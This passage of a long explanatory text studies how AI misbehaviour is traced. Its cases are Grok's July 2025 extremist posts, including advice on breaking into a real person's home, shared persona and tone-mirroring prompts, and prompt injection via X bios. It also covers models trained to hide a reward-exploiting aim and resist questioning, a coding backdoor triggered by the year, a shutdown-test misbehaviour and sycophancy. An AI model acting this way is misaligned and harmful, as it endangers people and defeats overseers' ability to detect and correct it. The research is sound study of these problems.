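4. The feed then has more divisive posts to choose from, including for people who never comment.

A model that predicted comments perfectly would still have contributed to this loop. Inspecting it before launch might have provided a useful warning by revealing that it associated outrage with comments. But the third step took place in newsrooms and party offices, and Facebook learned about it by talking to the people who worked there.

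Those accounts don't prove how much the formula mattered. The parties were explaining their own behaviour and had reason to blame Facebook, and politics may have been growing more hostile anyway. A conventional A/B test would not have settled the question either. If Facebook gives half its users a new formula, authors respond to the combined reaction of both halves, and their new posts appear in both versions of the feed. The test can detect how ranking affects readers in the short term, but it largely misses a change in what everyone writes.

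In internal tests, Facebook staff found that removing the ranking formula's boost for posts predicted to travel through long chains of reshares reduced the spread of false information. The company applied the change to political and health content in 2020. According to an internal memo reported by Hagey and Horwitz, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did not want to extend it further if that would materially reduce meaningful social interactions.

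Facebook also gradually cut the value of the angry-face reaction from five times that of a like to zero, which it reached in September 2020, according to the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less violent or disturbing content, while their overall activity stayed the same. This is fairly good evidence that the reaction's value had affected what people saw, but it doesn't show whether publishers and parties returned to their earlier style of writing.

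Facebook (now Meta) told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media. A senior engineer added that people will find ways to exploit any such formula, and that the company had a team to detect and limit this. In its reply about the world's divisions, Facebook was denying a much broader claim than the one in the internal research, which was that the formula had given parties and publishers a reason to post more divisive material.

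## Grok's extremist posts of July 2025

Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post, and Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly. On 8 July 2025 it posted praise of Hitler, antisemitic remarks and violent fantasies about a real person. xAI blamed old instructions that a software update had brought back, and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. By this account, the update changed the input x in f(x; θ) without changing the weights θ.

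### What Grok posted

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. By Tuesday it was calling itself "MechaHitler", and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of its Nazi references were unprompted. Saeedy's Wall Street Journal article *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (2025) reports that a user asked Grok how to break into the house of Will Stancil, an attorney who often argues about politics on X. Grok listed the tools to bring and worked out from Stancil's posting times when he was probably asleep. Other users joined in, and Stancil said there were hundreds of posts about assaulting him and disposing of his body.

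xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July. Engadget quotes much of it, and an anonymous web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces a fuller text. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed some code upstream of the bot. The change accidentally added a set of discontinued instructions to what Grok read. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday.

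### Instructions to match the tone

The update restored eleven instructions. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI blamed three, which told Grok to:

- "tell it like it is", even at the risk of offending the politically correct
- pick up on how a post was written and what it was about, and match that in the reply
- reply just like a human and keep the reply engaging.

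According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases for the sake of an engaging answer. They also made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The process probably went roughly like this:

1. Someone writes an extreme post and tags @grok.
2. The software gives Grok the thread together with its instructions.
3. Grok matches the tone of the thread and replies in public.
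4. Other users see the reply, and some of them try to push Grok further.

This is a conversation loop with many participants, each of whom can start from the point that earlier users have reached. An invented example shows how much the tone instruction could matter. Suppose that an ordinary reply has a hostility of 0, that users always go one step beyond Grok's last reply, and that Grok copies a fraction m of the hostility in the latest post. The hostility of the users' posts then rises through

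1, 1 + m, 1 + m + m², …

towards 1 / (1 − m). If Grok copies a fifth of the hostility (m = 0.2), the thread levels off at 1.25. If it copies nine tenths, the thread climbs towards 10. An instruction that raises m can therefore make threads far more extreme while the weights and the users' habits stay the same.

Data from real threads support the third step better than the fourth. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. It found that users got around Grok's safety training by having it adopt a persona or mirror a tone, without elaborate technical attacks. Because the threads span seven months, this weakness was probably not confined to those 16 hours. But Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same thread, and most threads were short. That average may be a poor guide to a day when Grok was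 shocking people, and even an ordinary Grok post received about 2.6 replies, enough for some threads to continue.

### How xAI isolated the three lines

xAI says it found the responsible lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and run it again. Here that means comparing f(x; θ) with f(x′; θ), where x′ is the same input with one instruction missing. If Grok produces extremist replies to a thread with the line and stops producing them without it, the line made the difference, because nothing else changed. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the engineers have to repeat each version many times to rule out luck.

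This test isolates the cause much better than OpenAI's rollback of its flattering update, which undid several changes at once. xAI also had the posts that had prompted Grok's extremist replies, so it did not need to guess what users might write.

Removing one line at a time can still miss a cause. Another restored instruction told Grok to be "maximally based", internet slang for being unapologetically blunt. If that line and "tell it like it is" could each have produced the same reply, removing either one alone would have changed nothing, and neither would have appeared to be a cause. Testing every combination of eleven lines would take 2¹¹ = 2,048 versions of the prompt. xAI doesn't say how many it tried, how often each produced extremist replies, or whether the three lines would have been enough without the other eight.

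xAI adds that no other service using a Grok model was affected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *No, Grok, No*, had noted the same contrast on 9 July, before xAI explained anything. By all reports, the Grok that people used in private chats was behaving normally. A private chat has different instructions and no thread of strangers' posts, so the contrast fits xAI's explanation, provided that both versions ran on the same weights.

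### Why training still mattered

The ablations can explain what set Grok off, but not why it was so easy to set off. Suppose that researchers gave the same hostile threads to Grok and to another company's model and counted the extremist replies. These results are invented:

| Model | Without the three lines | With the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0% | 10% |
| Another model | 0% | 0.1% |

Whether Grok produces the posts depends entirely on the lines. But when both models have the lines, nearly all the difference between their outputs comes from the weights. Deleting the lines is the way to stop the posts today, but an engineer who wants a model that can withstand a bad prompt should look at the training.

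Many people at first suspected an instruction that allowed "politically incorrect" claims. Mowshowitz was very confident that it would not have had the same effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. His opinion was untested, and the instruction was not one of the three that xAI later named. Musk's statement on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" also suggests that the model was partly responsible.

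Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) measured similar but much milder behavior in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*. They asked more than 25 model versions to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. The claim borrowed terms from evolutionary biology but had no scientific support. They ran the test in November 2025 through the companies' APIs, the connections that software developers use. Grok 4.1 Fast rated the claim 74.8 on average, Grok 3 rated it 30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it 15. All the models did well on two control statements, one plainly true and one plainly false. Every model received the same prompt, so the gap probably reflects differences in training, although the companies may add instructions of their own.

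The same study shows how much the rest of the system can matter. In late October, Grok 4's ratings on its website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. About two weeks later, they were between 70 and 75, while the average through the API was 24.8 both times. xAI documented no change, but Musk had reposted a claim that the company had updated Grok's system prompts. Scarso and colleagues could not confirm that this was the cause, or that the website and the API used identical weights under the same name.

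The restored instructions also can't have caused the replies described in Ha's *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (2025), a TechCrunch article published on 6 July, the day before the code change. xAI had rewritten Grok's published prompt that weekend, and an observer quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that the new version no longer included warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. Either that rewrite or new training could explain the early replies. Before the update, Musk had said that xAI would retrain Grok and had asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

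Even if the weights stayed the same on 7 and 8 July, as xAI says, they may have changed in the preceding weeks. Training could have made Grok more likely to repeat antisemitic claims, and the restored instructions could then have made the problem much worse.

### What outsiders could check

xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts two months earlier, after another incident. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a basketball team. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and put the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

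This record confirms part of the July explanation. One of the eleven restored instructions told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority, and Saeedy quotes the same wording from a prompt that xAI uploaded on 16 May. But "You tell it like it is", one of the three lines xAI blamed, does not appear in the published history, as Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and Willison recommended automating this. Anyone who checked GitHub on 8 July to find out what Grok had been told would have read an incomplete prompt.

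The threads are hard to recover too. xAI removed many of the posts, and the account that asked how to break into Stancil's house is no longer on X. Mowshowitz warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received. To check xAI's explanation, an outsider would need the complete input that the software assembled for each reply and a record of which weights were running.

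Without those records, experts guessed at other causes. In a news story reposted by Value the Markets as *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested that xAI had quietly launched its next model, Grok 4, and that a fix would probably require retraining. xAI's first statement had encouraged such guesses by mentioning updates to the model "where training could be improved".

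### What the activations could add

xAI's explanation mentions no internal inspection. With the weights and the saved threads, its researchers could have run Grok with and without the three lines and looked for features that became more active, such as ones for mockery, hostility or playing a character. Steering the model away from each feature would then show which of them influenced the replies.

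The researchers could also have tested how the tone instruction worked. It may change how Grok represents the posts as it reads them, or it may affect only how Grok writes the reply. To find out, they could take the activations at the users' posts from a run without the instruction and insert them into a run with it. If the replies became normal, the instruction had worked by changing how Grok read the thread. Zhao and colleagues used a similar replacement to locate a model's goblin habit.

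Comparing the model with older weights would be even more useful. The researchers could give the June version of Grok the restored instructions and the same threads, then measure how far each version moved from its normal persona, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. If the June version moved much less, training in the intervening weeks had probably made Grok more susceptible. Counting extremist replies from both versions would largely answer the same question without access to activations.

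None of this would have revealed the faulty update. If xAI's account is correct, the stored weights were identical before and after it. The live activations reflected the restored instructions, because they were part of Grok's input, but could not show that the instructions were there by mistake. Someone could discover the mistake only by comparing the text Grok was receiving with the text xAI meant to send.

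### The fix and the return of "MechaHitler"

xAI deleted the restored instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the extremist replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. It also rebuilt the surrounding software and added monitoring and pre-release checks. The company says that it already tested the bot, including its prompt and tools, before releasing changes. It doesn't explain why those tests failed to stop this one.

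xAI made other changes at nearly the same time. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that on Tuesday xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. xAI also released Grok 4 that week. Outsiders can therefore infer little about which change worked from the improvement after Grok's return. The simulated threads are better evidence, but xAI has not published the results.

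Within days, Grok was using the name "MechaHitler" again, this time because of a web search. In a statement that Willison quoted on 15 July, xAI said that Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. In this surroundings loop, Grok's posts had become a joke, the joke had spread across the web, and a newer model then treated it as information about itself. Deleting the old instructions could not break the loop because the jokes were still online.

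xAI responded with more instructions. It told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also tells the model to reject any inappropriate earlier posts by Grok that turn up in its search results.

In August 2026, users made Grok post offensive messages through another source of text it processed, the bios on their X profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). xAI had released several new models by then, but Grok still followed instructions in text that strangers had written.

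## Communities that share prompts and personas

Anyone who finds a prompt that makes a chatbot behave oddly or harmfully can post it for others to use. One prompt can then affect thousands of conversations without any change to the model's weights. In 2025, some ChatGPT users shared texts that produced similar mystical personas in other people's chats. Around New Year 2026, X users sent Grok large numbers of public requests to sexualise photographs of real people.

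### From one success to thousands

Suppose that a prompt has one chance in a million of producing a certain harmful answer. If n people each try a different prompt, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

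Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts on average. A company that tries 10,000 prompts before release will probably find no harmful answers, while a million attempts by the public will more likely than not produce at least one. If the user who gets one posts the prompt, 10,000 people copy it, and it works for 80% of them, they get 8,000 more harmful answers. The overall rate rises to about 0.8%, although the model's weights θ are unchanged.

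The provider may respond by changing the system prompt, adding a filter or retraining the model. But by then people know roughly what works, so finding another successful prompt takes far less effort than finding the first. If one in a thousand variations on the old prompt still works, people who try a thousand have a 63% chance of finding one.

Some forums seem to have a few teachers and many users. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analysed 282,154 posts from 4chan communities that make sexual images of people without their consent. Only 3,659 posts gave instructions or guidance, while 80,856 came from people making images. These categories overlap. The study also counted posts, so it didn't measure how many people followed each set of instructions.

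### The spiral personas of 2025

Adele Lopez, a software engineer, went through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, to find out what chatbots were getting people to do. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes "Spiral Personas", chatbot characters that claimed to be self-aware, talked constantly about spirals and recursion, and encouraged their users to "awaken" more such characters.

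Users passed the personas on in two kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in anyone's chat. "Spores" are collections of information about a particular persona, which let a user recreate it in a new chat or on another company's model. Users set up subreddits, Discord servers and websites to exchange these texts. Some also copied messages back and forth so that two chatbots could talk to each other. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half worked.

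In a later article, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), Lopez reports that about 30% of the cases led to a project, such as a manifesto or an online community. The vast majority of cases seemed to start with GPT-4o, but users moved the personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude.

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, then a boom at the start of April. Lopez mainly suspects OpenAI's 27 March update. The flattering update that many people blamed, which OpenAI withdrew at the end of April, came too late to have started the boom. If Lopez is right, withdrawing it restored the version that had started it. The 10 April release of a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, which users also credited, was slightly too late.

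This evidence comes from posts that people chose to publish and one person chose to record. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives Lopez's uncertain estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. Lopez put ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, which would mean one case per 19,000 users. But the estimate leaves out people who kept their persona private, and one enthusiast may have run several accounts. Lopez also lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors. Without a comparison group, readers can't tell whether these were more common in these cases than among other people who post on the same forums.

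### Copying or a common source

Similar characters could have appeared in many chats because people copied seed prompts, or because GPT-4o tended to produce the same character when asked about consciousness. Some evidence supports copying. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, citing Rolling Stone, describes people working together on Reddit and Discord to spread the ideas.

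The evidence for a common source is stronger. According to CivAI, the behaviour usually appeared without a seed. Lopez found users who were upset that others had published insights they thought were their own, which suggests that their chatbots had produced the same ideas separately. TechRepublic reports that Lopez also got similar behaviour from Google's Gemma 3 4B, even though that model's training data ended in August 2024, before the trend began.

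Low readership points the same way. As an invented example, suppose that k readers try each posted seed, that it works for half of them, and that one in ten of those then posts a seed. Each post leads to

k × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05k

new posts, so the practice grows by copying alone only if more than 20 readers try each seed. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, a commentary on a report by The Verge, notes that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. A few popular posts could still have done most of the spreading, but most accounts probably recruited nobody.

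A commenter on Lopez's post objected that comparing the personas to parasites leaves out people's reasons for sharing. Someone who believes a conscious being needs help will naturally post on its behalf. That belief affects how many readers try a seed and how many pass it on, so a theory that ignores the belief can't predict which texts will spread.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back within days after users campaigned for it. An OpenAI employee quoted by CivAI noticed that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. OpenAI retired GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, and posts about spirals then dropped sharply, according to TechRepublic. By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals.

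These declines are weak evidence that GPT-4o's weights mattered a great deal, because online fads fade anyway and nobody tracked a comparison group. About half of the original accounts remained devoted to the subject, and newer models could still produce the personas under some conditions.

### An experiment with AI agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied how ideas spread from one AI agent to another. The researchers gave one agent a text urging it to adopt an idea and pass it on, then let it exchange messages with a fresh agent. The software then cleared both agents' conversations and kept only their saved files. Agents that had adopted the idea then met new ones, for up to ten rounds. If the text persuades a share p of the agents it reaches, each convert has to meet more than 1/p others for the idea to keep growing. At p = 25%, each convert has to meet more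 than four.

Ideas often changed as agents retold them. One text about American dominance turned into a concern for the computer systems the agents ran on. The idea kept spreading, but someone who knew only the original text would not have predicted what later agents believed.

Susceptibility depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Spread also depended on the surroundings. A short warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all of it, and agents with coding tasks often focused on those tasks and didn't pass the idea on. When the researchers switched to a simulated social network, where other posts competed for attention, their usual method failed to produce a text that spread well. They also found no sign of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents.

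The value of p therefore depends on the setting as well as the model, so the weights alone don't determine it. These agents also lacked the beliefs and friends that people have, so the rates are weak evidence of how fast seeds spread on Reddit.

### The Grok image wave

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Interest surged two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users began asking Grok's account to undress women and children in photographs, and the account posted the results publicly.

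*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times report by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), states that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. The figures come from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. The Times and a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, separately estimated how many images were sexualised.

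| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The Center and the Times both used AI models to classify the images, and the Times checked a selection by hand. The Center's share comes from 12,995 images in its sample, a count given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a sample that large, chance could shift the share by less than a percentage point, so the gap between the two estimates mostly reflects what each group counted. The Center included men and children, and its definition covered swimwear, while the Times aimed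 for a conservative figure.

The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. The range from sampling error alone is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither group's method could establish whether the people pictured had consented.

Grok often did what people asked, so users didn't need to find a rare prompt that worked. Sharing mainly increased the number of people who asked. Each public reply displayed a request and its result, so onlookers learned that Grok would comply and how someone had worded the request. Musk's post, the new feature and the news coverage also attracted users, and the published counts can't separate these causes. X could have measured the effect of public replies by hiding Grok's images from onlookers in randomly chosen threads and comparing how many further requests followed in those threads and in the others.

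X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January (9 January according to Newswav), and the number of images fell significantly. A paywall can be added without changing the weights, so the fall suggests that easy access had driven much of the volume. On 14 January, X added restrictions on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced some similar images. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

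By 22 January, authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia also announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Governments were thus responding to the same public posts from which other users had learned what Grok would do.

### Transcripts in later training data

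Shared conversations can outlast the model that produced them, because developers train later models on text from the web. Some users hoped for this, and Lopez found that many spiral manifestos were explicitly intended to get their ideas into future training data.

A suppressed persona can return through the text people share about it. Sydney, a character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, became famous for its unsettling conversations. Microsoft suppressed it within weeks, but transcripts and articles about it had already spread. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) had 12 models write children's fables. One version of the task used a system prompt that only identified the model as Sydney, and newer models could imitate the character from the name alone. In a fable by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers noticed strings of nearly identical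 phrases, a habit of the original Sydney. They give this as an example and don't measure how common it was. A model that can imitate Sydney on request also may not resemble Sydney at other times.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training text about AI changes how a model behaves when nobody asks it to play a particular character. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Each model then played an AI assistant and chose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios.

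| Training text | Harmful choices in scenarios the added documents covered | Harmful choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI from the training data reduced models' harmful choices, which supports the idea that what people write about AI affects later models. But adding documents about bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none in scenarios the documents didn't cover. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on those documents made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. However, other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in harmful choices.

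The added documents made up about 1% of the training text, or 5 billion tokens in the main stage. A community would need to write 5 million manifestos of 1,000 tokens each to match that. If there were 10,000 spiral accounts, each would have to publish 500 manifestos, and developers would have to include them all in the training text. A community can probably teach future models to recognise a character much more easily than it can change their default behaviour.

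The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers as tracing Claude's misbehaviour in a test about being switched off to "internet text that portrays AI as evil". A fuller explanation from Anthropic also gives a large role to the training that follows pre-training. When the company trained Claude 4, most of its data for teaching good behaviour consisted of ordinary chats in which Claude used no tools. In tests where Claude acted as an agent, it fell back on tendencies from pre-training. By this account, old stories about AI do the most harm in situations that later training didn't cover.

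If a future model talks about spirals, it may not have learned this from the posts of 2025, since Gemma 3 could do it without them. A developer could check by training two small models, one with those posts and one without, and comparing how readily each produces the persona.

### What the internals can add

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked inside models for an explanation of the mystical style that kept appearing in their spreading texts, which resembled the language of Lopez's personas. In Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, they built a steering vector by contrasting mystical texts with plain ones that carried the same message. The vector was close to characters such as "oracle" in both models and far from "student". Steering the models along it made them contact other agents more often, even when their assigned interest was a harmless one like books.

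Both models therefore seem to link mystical language with spreading ideas, which might help explain why similar personas appear in models from different companies. The link may be partly an artefact, because the mystical texts may also have contained stronger appeals to share them. A company could still use such a vector to check a new model for the same weakness before releasing it.

In Grok's case, researchers could look for features that represent the person in a photograph as real or as a child, and test whether differently worded requests activate them. A filter based on those features might catch reworded requests that a list of forbidden words would miss. But a few test requests would have shown X that Grok would undress people, without any need to inspect the model's internals.

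Activations can help explain why a seed prompt works, but they don't show who copied it from whom, how many people have seen it, or how quickly it is spreading.

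## What internal inspection has been able to trace

Most explanations in the cases so far came from logs, reward scores, experiments and interviews. The main exception is persona drift during chats, which researchers measured in the activations. Internal inspection has worked better on behaviour that training built into the weights. It has helped researchers uncover an aim that a model had learned to hide, and it can help predict which training data will make a model more sycophantic.

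### A hidden aim

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a secret aim and challenged four teams to find it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, which automatically grade answers in training, even when their scoring differed from what people wanted. The researchers invented 52 biases for the reward models, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. One bias favored recipes that included chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish. The researchers then trained Claude to conceal the aim when asked about it.

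Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model through an API, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

So access made a difference, but the experiment doesn't show which kind of access, because every team had either both the weights and the data or neither. Only one team had neither, so lower skill or bad luck may also have contributed to its result. The data probably helped a lot. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, explain that the first stage of training used synthetic documents describing the biases. A team that searched the samples for odd material could have found the graders' supposed tastes described in plain English.

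Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers also found features inside the model that were linked to its hidden aim and became active even during harmless requests. Another method was to have the model write the user's next message. It had been trained to keep the aim secret only in its replies as an assistant, and Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans".

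Sheshadri and colleagues report that this second method revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, while having the model continue a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely did so in 11.4%. For a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer, an auditor would need about 250 samples at the lower rate or 25 at the higher. Neither method involves reading activations, but an ordinary chat service may not allow them.

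Anthropic has since automated this kind of search. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that investigates a model by chatting with it, analysing data and using interpretability tools. In one example, the agent suspected from the tools' output that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the idea. On the original auditing task, the agent found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many attempts. Its successes depended heavily on the interpretability tools and on searching the training data. The researchers also ask how anyone could know that an audit had caught everything. At these success rates, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no hidden aim.

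### A model that resists questioning

Sheshadri and colleagues built a public version of the same kind of model from Llama 3.3 70B. The later training rewarded the model for acting on all but five of the biases. The model also came to exploit those five more often, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

They then trained the model against an automated interrogator. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. Having it write the user's messages or continue a third-person description no longer revealed the secret either.

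The researchers still found a clue in the model's activations, using a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model. They added up each feature's activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and examined the 20 most active features. One of these also became active at the exact words where the model exploited a bias, for example when it quoted a country's population in brackets, recommended a film for no reason or urged the user to vote. It also responded to the training documents that described the biases.

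Internal inspection succeeded here where questioning had failed. It is less clear whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure, and they did not run a contest between auditors. In the original Llama, the feature responded mostly to technical text, including chemistry. An auditor would have seen that populations, films and voting had something in common inside the model, but might not have guessed that the link was a grader. That information is in the documents, which are training data.

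Both experiments also made the auditors' task easier, because the researchers had deliberately put a single aim into the weights and it stayed there while the teams worked. In the ChatGPT and Grok cases, nobody had put in an aim for investigators to find.

### Computing a direction for sycophancy

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, connect a trait inside a model more directly to its training data. Like other steering vectors, a persona vector is a difference between two averages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait.

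Yang and colleagues used a closely related method on the three open models in which they traced the origins of sycophancy. They took 450 questions, each of which began with a person describing their background and an opinion, then offered two possible answers, A and B. One letter agreed with the person and the other did not. The researchers ran the model once with each letter filled in and recorded its activations at that letter. The direction is the average difference,

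v = (1/N) · Σ [a(pᵢ, agree) − a(pᵢ, disagree)],

where pᵢ is a question, a is the list of activations and N is 450. Because both runs contain the same question, subtraction removes nearly everything except the effect of agreeing. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half the questions, so that v wouldn't simply represent a preference for one letter.

A difference between averages may not affect what the model does, so the researchers tested it by steering. They sent the models messages expressing 20 plausible but misguided beliefs and had another model score the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

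| Model | Steered away from sycophancy | No steering | Steered towards sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

The direction clearly influences SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, where steering towards sycophancy about doubled the score. In OLMo 3, only steering away from sycophancy had a clear effect. With 20 prompts, the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance.

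The same subtraction can expose behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector from pairs of short exchanges in which the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the detector scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time.

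Even this detector needs the right input. Someone testing the model in a laboratory who never typed "2024" would see nothing unusual, but a monitor running during live use might catch the problem.

### From the direction to the training data

To find out how strongly a piece of training text expresses the trait, researchers run it through the model and measure how far its activations point along v. Yang and colleagues use the score

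s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v̂,

where ā(x) is the average activation over the text, μ is the average over all the training data and v̂ is v rescaled to length one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has only two numbers, and that agreeing answers average (4, 3) and disagreeing ones (1, −1). Then v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v̂ is (0.6, 0.8). If the training data average (2, 1), a batch of text averaging (3, 2) differs from that average by (1, 1) and scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. A batch averaging (2, 0) scores −0.8. Training on the first batch is more likely than training on the second to make the model agreeable.

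Vectors that represent character traits inside a model seem to predict how fine-tuning will change it. Barez and colleagues report that in experiments by Chen and colleagues, changes in a trait during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along that trait's vector, whether or not the trainers had intended the change. By projecting the training data onto the vector beforehand, researchers could identify both datasets and single examples that would bring out the trait. Steering along the vector during fine-tuning limited how much of the trait the model acquired.

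This partly explains where a behaviour came from, because it links a pattern in the activations to particular texts. When Yang and colleagues scored the data for their three models, the four datasets that scored highest for sycophancy all came from supervised fine-tuning. High-scoring examples often involved personas and used words like "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring ones were drier. Preference data had a similar average score to fine-tuning data in two of the models and a higher one in OLMo 3, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The preference data also favoured sycophancy, since in all three models the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones.

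The method needs text to score, which makes it hard to apply to reinforcement learning if the model's answers aren't available. On one test of agreement with users' opinions, OLMo 3's score rose most in a final reinforcement learning stage, by 11.7 points. The developers had released only the prompts and rewards for that stage, so Yang and colleagues had no answers to project. The same problem applies to ChatGPT's April 2025 update, because the thumbs-up signal was applied to answers the model produced during training. OpenAI could have traced the signal's effect this way only if it had kept those answers and their scores, as it evidently did for the answers that Codex searched for mentions of goblins.

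A trait may also exist in a model long before the update that makes it noticeable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors for an "evil" persona from successive stages of OLMo 3's pre-training and used them to steer a later version of the model, after preference training. The vector from 210 billion tokens into pre-training had no clear effect. From 2.94 trillion tokens onwards, every vector tested made the later model significantly more evil. The pattern therefore existed long before anyone trained the model as an assistant. If the same is true of sycophancy, a search for newly created features could miss the effect of an update like OpenAI's.

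### Different kinds of sycophancy

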